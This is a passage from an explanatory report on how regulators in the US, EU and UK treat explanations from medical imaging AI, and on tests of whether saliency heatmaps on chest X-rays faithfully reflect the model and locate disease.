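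The labelling rules are useful to purchasers. For detection-and-diagnosis software, the manufacturer must explain how users should interpret the output, describe situations in which the device may fail, and break down test results by relevant confounders (factors that could distort the results). A committee can check the labelling for separate results on films with and without chest drains, because an overall figure can hide the difference, as it did for the model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. If the breakdown is missing, the committee should ask for it before looking at any heatmaps.

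A June 2026 rule also helps hospitals that need to reconstruct a decision. It covers software that takes measurements from images and that the manufacturer may update under a plan agreed in advance. The labelling must include a version history and a description of how users will learn of changes.

### What cleared products show

The popularity of heatmaps in research is a poor guide to what clinicians see in American products. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) reviewed the FDA's public summaries of 104 image-reading products it cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. The largest group gave no explanation. Among the rest, showing a location was by far the most common approach. Five products described a finding in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, and one retrieved similar cases from its training data. None offered a counterfactual, an image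 altered just enough to reverse the model's prediction.

The category rules explain much of this pattern. About 61 of the products (59%) were triage software, including all 14 for bleeding in the brain. Triage software could not mark a location, so the usual output was a yes or no. McNamara and colleagues also cite a letter in which the FDA reminded clinicians that triage software for blocked brain arteries is not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage. A clinician who treats a missing alert as an all-clear is therefore misusing the software.

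McNamara and colleagues count both heatmaps and bounding boxes as explanations, so the count can't be used to tell how many products use an attribution method. When developers have trained a model to find lesions, the boxes it draws are part of its prediction, whereas a Grad-CAM heatmap is only a post-hoc explanation of a prediction. Both may appear to help locate disease, so a purchaser has to ask the vendor which one the screen shows.

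The figures also depend on summaries that manufacturers submitted, though two researchers checked each product and consulted online documentation in a few unclear cases. The count leaves out products in general image-processing categories and everything cleared since October 2023, so its percentages apply to an earlier market. The restriction on triage software is still in force.

### American principles, drafts and health-record rules

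In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued joint principles, which the MHRA published as *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The principles cover explanations of individual outputs, but only as one part of transparency. The regulators define "logic" as "information about how an output or result was reached", or about the grounds for a decision. They define explainability as how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic. They consider it good practice to provide the logic when it is "available and easily understood".

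A heatmap could count as such information if it were faithful. The regulators define explainability by whether a person can understand the account, and they propose no way to check that the account is true. A convincing but false heatmap should fail because it does not show how the model reached its output, but a vendor who tested only whether radiologists understood the heatmap would not discover that it was false. The principles are voluntary. The regulators also ask for information about the device's known failure modes, groups missing from the data and confidence intervals for the outputs, which may help more with a single patient than a heatmap would.

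The FDA's main document on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. The agency published it in January 2025, marked "Not for implementation". FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* placed the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to its top priorities for the following 12 months. Until the final version appears, a manufacturer can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but a hospital cannot hold anyone to it.

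The draft treats an explanation as part of the user interface. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that manufacturers should describe the interface, the user's workflow and any connected systems, and consider all of these in human-factors testing, which examines how people use a device. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the draft also includes appendices on designing for transparency and evaluating usability, and a sample model card, which is a short standard summary of a model. A manufacturer would therefore describe a heatmap and test it with users, but could not substitute it for the model card.

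Vendors' files may also cite guidance that no longer applies. According to Mondaq's article on deregulation, the FDA withdrew on 7 January 2026 its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The withdrawal did not affect the binding rules for each category of imaging software.

Predictive tools inside electronic health records may fall under separate federal rules on health IT. *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's announcement of the joint principles, points to HTI-1, a final rule that the government's health-IT office released in January 2024. HTI-1 requires developers of certified record systems to give users access to "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, uses to avoid, input features, external validation and measures of performance. These attributes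 are all device information, so a heatmap would not satisfy the rule. The rule may not cover an imaging product that a hospital buys separately. In December 2025 the office proposed to remove these requirements, so a hospital that wants the information should require it in the contract, which will still apply if the rule changes.

Products that write their explanations in sentences may eventually face different tests. On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that depend on generative AI, and took comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no current expectations. One idea in the discussion paper is a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.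 Taylor reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on the subject in the same 12-month period.

### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is one of two layers of European law on medical AI. It requires a product to have a CE mark before sale, and *How AI should be used in radiology* counts over 200 radiology AI products that have one. Manufacturers must provide information about the device, such as its intended purpose, performance and remaining risks. The MDR has no general requirement to explain individual outputs, so a manufacturer can comply without providing a heatmap.

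Manufacturers that do supply a heatmap should be careful how they advertise it. Under the MDR, a device's intended purpose includes the uses the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions and in promotional or sales materials. If a manufacturer promises in a brochure that the heatmap helps radiologists find pneumothoraces they would have missed, a hospital can treat that promise as part of the intended purpose and ask for the clinical evidence behind it.

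The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical devices with AI that an independent body must assess before sale, as is required for most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer here is the hospital. Most of the required instructions again describe the device, including its accuracy, foreseeable risks and performance for particular groups of patients.

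Article 13 also covers individual outputs by requiring the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output". A manufacturer might use a heatmap to help meet this article, but it would not be enough, since a radiologist cannot learn from it how often a score of 0.91 is right. The article does not specifically require heatmaps, so a manufacturer could argue that a calibrated probability with clear instructions makes the output easier to interpret.

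Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. The Act mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help them interpret an output. The two articles can conflict. If radiologists overrule fewer wrong outputs when they see a heatmap, the manufacturer might cite the heatmap to satisfy Article 13 even though the heatmap weakens the oversight that Article 14 is meant to protect.

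Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to giving patients a right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage and eligibility for public healthcare services. It does not normally apply to ordinary diagnostic software, which is high-risk under a different annex because it is a regulated product. Where the right does apply, a heatmap would be a poor answer, because the patient is entitled to know what part the system played in a human decision. This is close to Ploug and Holm's question about why the doctor did or did not follow the AI.

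Manufacturers have more time to comply than the original Act gave them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply directly. The Commission could then add comparable requirements through device law. A manufacturer should check the proposal's status before relying on the 2028 date. In the meantime the MDR applies, including to everything the manufacturer claims for its heatmap.

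### The United Kingdom

The MHRA regulates medical software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate current AI and contain no specific duty to explain an output. Its position on explanations comes from the 2024 joint principles, under which a manufacturer should provide the model's logic when it is available and easily understood. A heatmap could be part of good practice, but a product without one can still comply. The agency describes the principles as "considerations", so a hospital that wants more has to ask for it in its purchasing terms.

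New British rules may follow, at least for generative products. At an industry conference in Boston in October 2026, American and British officials discussed regulatory frameworks better suited to such products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The discussion does not change what manufacturers have to submit.

### Evidence to ask the manufacturer for

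Regulators and purchasers can ask for evidence about an explanation even where no rule requires the manufacturer to provide one. Some of the requests below come directly from a legal text, while others reasonably apply a broader duty.

| Regime | What to ask for if the product shows a heatmap | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US rules for detection and diagnosis software | Accuracy of the marked location, results for readers with and without the device, and instructions for interpreting the marks | Binding |
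| US rule for triage software | An explanation of why the product marks a location at all | Binding |
| US decision-support guidance, for tools that do not analyse images or signals | Plain-language account of the method, data and validation, and in some cases tests of whether clinicians can review the basis | Recommendation |
| US draft on AI devices | Description of the heatmap as part of the interface, and results of testing with users | Draft |
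| US health-IT rule | Source attributes of the predictive tool, with or without a heatmap | Final rule of 2024, with removal of these requirements proposed in 2025 |
| Joint principles of the US, Canada and the UK | Account of how the heatmap relates to the model's logic, and evidence that the intended users understand it | Voluntary |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evidence for each benefit claimed for the heatmap, and an analysis of how it might mislead users | Binding |
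| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions for interpreting the heatmap, and evidence that users can still recognise and override wrong outputs | Due on 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

None of the binding rules in the table specifies a test of faithfulness, but the manufacturer's wording can give a committee grounds to ask for one. If the instructions say the patch "may contain a pneumothorax", the claim is about the disease, and localisation results are the right evidence. If they describe it as "the area that most influenced the AI's score", the claim is about the model, and the committee should ask how the manufacturer checked it, on which version of the software and with what result.

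## Testing whether the heatmap reflects the model

A manufacturer that describes the orange patch as the area that most influenced the score can test that claim on the model. For example, testers can alter the model's weights and check whether the map changes as expected, or alter the pixels under the patch and check whether the score does. However, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) observe in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* that much of the research on attribution in medical imaging relies on visual inspection of the maps rather than quantitative measurement.

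### Replacing the trained weights

If someone replaces a network's weights, meaning its learned parameters, with random numbers, a faithful heatmap should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
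3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

They ran the procedure in 17 stages on a network that classifies everyday photographs. As the weights became random, the maps changed for Grad-CAM and for the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a slight change in it would change the output. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps at every stage. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map. If a method gives almost the same map for a trained network and a random one, an auditor cannot use that map to find out whether the trained network relies on chest drains.

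The unchanged maps still look convincing. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the ribs, the border of the heart and perhaps the edge of a collapsed lung, which is where a radiologist would look.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization, because the method multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the pixel's difference from the blank reference image, which lets the photograph show through. But the signs, which separate pixels that raised the score from pixels that lowered it, became unrelated to the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. A heatmap that shows only the strength of each pixel's influence hides this change because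 it omits the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was random.

In another version of the test, the tester shuffles the diagnoses in the training set, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its heatmaps with those of the properly trained network. Adebayo and colleagues required over 95% accuracy on the training images with shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop maps changed in this test, but they still highlighted parts of the image that an observer would find plausible.

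### Why a pass or a fail can mislead

The result depends partly on the images. In a picture of one handwritten digit on an empty background, any network, trained or random, has only the digit to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps may then agree because both are right. They built tasks in which a network had to use one object and ignore another, and on these tasks Guided Backprop produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. A chest film is more cluttered than a digit image, but the lungs fill roughly the same area in most films, so the maps could agree for a similar reason.

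Noise can also earn a good result. Researchers often measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. It is 1 for identical images and about 0 for images with no structure in common. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are random speckle, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. A method that ignored the model and printed fresh noise each time would therefore pass easily. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, use this to explain why plain gradients, which resemble noise in many networks, do so well.

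Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to an empty corner of the film, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave that corner dark both before and after the change. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, the new class scores remained correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also have stayed partly the same. This objection is much weaker once every layer is random.

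Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one in which they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the model's output. Guided Backprop did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on the blurring test. Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders.

Researchers still conclude too much when a heatmap passes this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of network, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A clear failure is more informative. A committee can reject a map as an account of the model if it stays the same after every layer is randomised, on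 films where a random network would not be expected to highlight the same place.

### Removing what the heatmap highlights

The randomisation test requires the model's weights, which usually only the manufacturer has. A hospital can run a different test if it can submit altered films and read the scores. If the pixels the heatmap highlights raised the score, removing them should lower it. Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM this way by masking patches of photographs, and *RISE* (2018) turned the idea into two measures, deletion and insertion.

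In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in order of heatmap value, highest first, and records the model's score at each step. In the insertion test, the tester starts with a blank image and restores pixels in the same order. Each test's result is the area under the curve of score against the share of pixels changed. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a low area is good for deletion, because the score dropped quickly, and a high area is good for insertion.

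Suppose the tester takes the film with the score of 0.91 and changes one fifth of it at a time, first in the order given by the heatmap and then in random order.

| Share of film changed | Deletion, heatmap order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, heatmap order | Insertion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
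| 60% | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Area under the curve | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The first area is 0.2 × (0.91/2 + 0.41 + 0.21 + 0.11 + 0.06 + 0.05/2) = 0.25. This number means little on its own, because the score would eventually fall whatever the tester removed. The heatmap does well here because 0.25 is about half the area for random removal.

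*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply concentrated heatmaps score better on deletion and more spread-out ones on insertion. It recommends deletion because the first altered images are still close to the original, whereas insertion starts with a black image that resembles no real input.

Deletion also produces unrealistic images, and on X-rays the choice of fill can distort the result. Air looks black on an X-ray, so a black square over the top of the lung may itself resemble a pneumothorax and keep the score high. A grey square has sharp borders, which the network might respond to as it would to the edge of a collapsed lung. In either case, the score reflects the square as well as the loss of what it covered. Binder and colleagues filled regions from a blurred copy of the same image, which removes fine detail but stays closer to a real picture.

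An experiment in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows the size of the problem. A network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a uniform colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the first network failed because it had not been trained on such images.

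### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues therefore propose a test called remove and retrain. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scored pixels in each, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, it is not being tested on a kind of image it has never seen. If accuracy falls sharply, the map had found pixels that carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

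On three large collections of photographs, removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels did. Only two methods lowered accuracy clearly more than random removal. Both add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

Retraining solves one problem, but the tester is then no longer measuring the model that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their test with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, removing the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining gives the correct verdict.

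Their formula suggests a different reading. All 16 features share a source of noise, and the original model uses the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four. The quick fall in accuracy partly reflects this reliance. Retraining shows which parts of the data contain useful information, while a radiologist looking at a heatmap wants to know what this particular model used. The two can differ in medicine too. If a model relies on the tip of a chest drain and the tester removes the tip from every film, a retrained model can learn to recognise the rest of the tube. Its accuracy then barely changes, even though the heatmap correctly showed what the first model used.

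The shape of the map also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs without using any model. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28% when they formed one random rectangle. The researchers then blurred real attribution maps with a standard filter, which cannot add information about the model, yet the result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second filter improved it in 74, and a refined version of the test had the same weakness. A smooth map may therefore score better than a speckled one because removing the pixels it highlights removes whole objects.

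A hospital should therefore run the deletion test on the product it intends to use, without retraining it. To limit the distortion, it can fill the removed regions from a blurred copy of the film and compare the fall in score with the fall after removing random regions of the same size and shape. If removing the highlighted region lowers the score no more than removing the random ones, the manufacturer's claim about the patch is in doubt.

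### Planting a feature whose effect is known

Researchers can also build a task for which they know what the correct heatmap looks like. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Each was right 99% of the time. The first network could do this only by using the added shape, so its heatmaps should highlight the shape, while the second network's should highlight the digit. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed the test.

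The researchers also placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. The network was correct about 77% of the time. In their examples, its maps highlighted the espresso, while maps from untrained networks covered both photographs.

A tester could do something similar with chest X-rays. The tester tosses a coin for each film, labels the film positive if the coin lands heads, and prints a small marker in one corner of every positive film. The anatomy in a film is unrelated to the coin toss, so a network that classifies new films almost perfectly must be using the marker. A heatmap that highlights the lung is then wrong, however reasonable it looks. The films must be new because a network can memorise random labels for the films it trained on.

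This is the most direct test of faithfulness, but it uses a network built for the purpose. A bright marker is also much easier to highlight than a faint line that crosses several ribs. There is little reason to use an attribution method that misses the marker, but a method that finds it may still fail on the subtler features a medical product uses.

### Checking whether the map is stable

Users also need to know whether a small, irrelevant change to the image can move the patch. The tester can add noise too faint for a radiologist to notice, confirm that the model's score has stayed the same, and compute the map again. If the patch moves from the top of the lung to the base, radiologists should not attach much meaning to its position. If the score also changes, the change in the map may be justified. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.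 The averages look cleaner, but they did worse than single maps in the retraining tests by Hooker and colleagues. A developer can also deliberately make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

The tester can also retrain the same network from a different random start. If the two versions are equally accurate but their maps differ, the attribution method may be erratic, or the versions may rely on different parts of the film. Faithful maps should differ in the second case, so this test cannot establish faithfulness. An edge detector would pass because it ignores the model and produces the same map for both versions. Comparing networks with different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers, leads to the same ambiguity. The results still matter in practice because radiologists who are used to one version's patches may misread those of a retrained model.

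Attribution methods can produce different heatmaps for the same model and film because they define a pixel's contribution differently. The reference image for Integrated Gradients, for example, is usually black, in which case a black pixel gets a score of zero. The air in a pneumothorax is among the darkest parts of a film, so the method gives it little colour even when the model relies on its darkness. Agreement between methods is only weak reassurance, because many of them use the same gradients. If a vendor tried several methods and kept the one whose maps radiologists liked best, it selected for plausibility, so a purchaser should ask how the vendor chose.

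### Eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays

The most thorough application of these tests to radiology is *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained two kinds of network, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, on each of two public collections of chest X-rays. The first had 10,675 films, on which experts had outlined each pneumothorax, and the second had 14,863 films with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The networks classified the films well, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.94. The researchers then made heatmaps with eight methods and ran four tests on them.

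They first tested how well the maps located the disease. For each pixel, they treated the map's value as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the experts' marking, and summarised the results as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. A perfect map has an AUPRC of 1. They compared the heatmaps with the output of networks trained specifically to locate disease. For pneumothorax they used a U-Net, which draws outlines, and for pneumonia a RetinaNet, which draws boxes. They also compared the heatmaps with a much cruder mask, the average of all the experts' markings, which is the same for every patient.

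On pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while the average mask scored 0.142 and the U-Net 0.404. On pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while the average mask scored 0.465 and the RetinaNet 0.596. XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by scoring whole regions instead of single pixels, beat the average mask on both collections, and no other method beat it on either. On pneumonia, two methods based on SmoothGrad located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

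For the randomisation test, Arun and colleagues randomised all the weights of the InceptionV3 network, layer by layer, and measured the SSIM between the maps before and after. A method passed if this SSIM was lower than the average SSIM between maps of different patients, meaning that randomising the weights changed the map more than switching to another patient's film did on average.

The other two tests measured stability. The repeatability test compared maps from two separately trained InceptionV3 networks, and the reproducibility test compared maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. The researchers set a minimum SSIM of 0.5 and also compared the heatmaps with pairs of separately trained U-Nets or RetinaNets. Each cell in the table gives the result for pneumothorax, then pneumonia.

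| Method | Locates disease better than the average mask | Passes randomisation | SSIM above 0.5 after retraining | SSIM above 0.5 across architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| SmoothGrad | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Integrated Gradients | No / no | No / no | No / no | No / no |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
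| Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| XRAI | Yes / yes | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes |
| Guided Backprop | No / no | Yes / yes | No / yes | No / no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / no | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | No / yes |

No method passed every test. The comparison with dedicated networks is the firmest result, because the gaps were large and statistically significant for all eight methods on both collections. A hospital that wants software to show where a pneumothorax is should buy a model trained to outline one. Heatmaps also localise poorly in three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that only 37 of 150 maps from a standard network highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and that none marked the lesion's core. However, poor localisation doesn't prove that a map is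 unfaithful, since the model may have relied on something other than the disease itself, such as a chest drain.

The stability results are harder to interpret. After retraining, SSIM on the pneumothorax films ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two U-Nets scored 0.976. The U-Net score is probably inflated, because most of an outline image is empty background, which matches easily. The threshold of 0.5 is simply the middle of the scale. Grad-CAM's coarse grid, 10 × 10 cells in these networks, may also lower its score, because a change in one cell alters a visible part of the map.

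XRAI shows why a heatmap should not be judged by its stability. It had the most stable maps and located disease best, yet it failed the randomisation test on both datasets. On pneumothorax, its maps before and after randomisation had an SSIM of 0.814, above its threshold of 0.631. Its maps may be stable partly because they depend only weakly on the model.

Other results in the randomisation column were decided by very small differences. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by scoring 0.430, just below its threshold of 0.435, and Guided Backprop passed with 0.355 against 0.359. The plain gradient failed with 0.250 against 0.239. Scores varied between films by much more than these margins, so a slightly different set of films could have reversed all three results. Guided Backprop also fell below its threshold only at the last stage.

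This helps explain why the verdicts conflict with those of Adebayo and colleagues, who passed the plain gradient and failed both Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. They also conflict with the group's own earlier work. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) is a short paper that used the pneumonia films and other measures of similarity. In that paper, the plain gradient and smoothed Integrated Gradients changed too little when the researchers randomised weights or labels, but both passed on pneumonia in the longer study. Grad-CAM has the most consistent record, since it responded to random weights in all three studies, but even its pass on pneumothorax was marginal. A published pass for an attribution method therefore shows little about a vendor's own product, and the vendor should repeat the test on its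 own model and films.

### What a proof about SHAP and Integrated Gradients rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular mathematical properties, completeness and linearity, do not guarantee that an attribution method is reliable on every model. A method is complete if the attributions for a patient add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output for a set of reference cases. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not show whether it is reliable.

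To see the difficulty, suppose three risk scores depend only on temperature, and a patient has a temperature of 38.5 °C. For each score, completeness requires temperature's attribution to equal the patient's score minus the average score.

| Model | Score at 38.0 °C | Score at 38.5 °C | Score at 39.0 °C | Average score of reference patients | Attribution to temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
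| A | 65 | 70 | 75 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 65 | 70 | 75 | 70 | 0 |

Temperature gets the same attribution in models A and B, although a slightly higher temperature would raise the score in A and lower it in B. Models A and C behave identically near this patient, but temperature gets 30 points in A and none in C. A clinician who took the zero to mean that model C ignores temperature would be wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials whose researchers made this mistake when they concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on survival results.

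The theorem extends this to models with many features. Someone who sees only the attributions may want to know how a model behaves near one patient, for instance whether its output depends on a watermark on the X-ray. For any rule they use to decide between two possible behaviours, specificity in the worst case can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity, which is no better than random guessing. For example, a rule that always detects at least 80% of the models that use the watermark cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 20% of those that do not.

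The proof requires a feature that can vary continuously around the patient's value, or at least take many values, and some reference cases outside the range in question. It also requires a family of models flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. It assumes that the user knows nothing else about the model and wants a guarantee that covers every model in the family. The theorem therefore does not show that every SHAP chart is wrong, since real training might produce mostly well-behaved models for which the attributions are informative.

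Bilodeau and colleagues tested for this in networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of non-medical images. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment, and the choice of reference image changed the results for Integrated Gradients. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at a patch of thousands, so the findings apply less to heatmaps than to SHAP charts of laboratory values.

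If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. The plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, a tester can alter the input many times and record the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. The test never raises a false alarm and detects over 90% of models that are sensitive, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. A computer can do that many runs overnight, before a hospital buys the product.

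## Testing whether the heatmap marks the disease and reveals shortcuts

The claim that a heatmap's orange patch "may contain a pneumothorax" is about the patient, so testers check it by comparing the patch with radiologists' outlines of the disease. Auditors also compare patches with anatomy to look for shortcuts. If the patches keep landing on chest drains or hospital markers, the model may have learned to rely on those instead of on signs of disease.

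### Overlap and hit rate

Testers usually score localisation in one of two ways. To measure overlap, they choose a cut-off, treat every part of the heatmap above it as highlighted, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both the highlighted region and the expert's outline ÷ area inside at least one of them

The IoU is 1 if the two shapes coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The hit rate is how often the hottest point of a heatmap falls inside the outline, regardless of the size of the patch. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a self-explainable model, uses both as its main localisation measures.

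The two can disagree. Suppose a film is divided into 100 cells, and the expert's outline of a pneumothorax covers eight of them.

| Heatmap | Highlighted cells | Highlighted cells inside the outline | IoU | Hottest cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 8 / 40 = 0.20 | Inside, a hit |
| B | 8 | 6 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 | Outside, a miss |

Heatmap A has the better hit rate, and B has the better overlap. A may be better for a radiologist who only wants to know where to look first, while someone who wants to estimate the size of the pneumothorax needs B. The IoU also depends on the cut-off. If testers highlight only the ten hottest cells of heatmap A, and six of those lie inside the outline, its IoU rises to 6 / 12 = 0.50, although the heatmap is the same. A purchaser should ask how the manufacturer chose the cut-off.

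Both measures need an outline of the disease, so testers can compute them only on films that show it. They don't measure which area the heatmap highlights when the model gives a false positive.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

The best-known comparison is CheXlocalize, which Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. It covers ten findings on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema (fluid in the lungs), a widened central chest, lung lesions, lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), pneumothorax, and support devices. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, all seven attribution methods the researchers tested consistently did worse than radiologists.

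*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the comparison worked. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for the test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists marked the same findings to provide a human score for comparison with the heatmaps. The heatmaps explained a DenseNet-121 trained to classify X-rays from the same hospital.

Averaged over nine findings (all but support devices), the hit rate was 59.9% for Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists. Choosing grid squares at random would have scored 11.9%. Grad-CAM did far better than chance, but its hottest point missed about two findings in five. The radiologists' score shows that experts often disagree about location, so 100% is not a realistic target.

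Coarse heatmaps may be part of the problem. The Decoder's *Clinical AI* reports that the researchers suspected that enlarging 14 × 14 maps to the size of the X-rays, typically 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, contributed to it.

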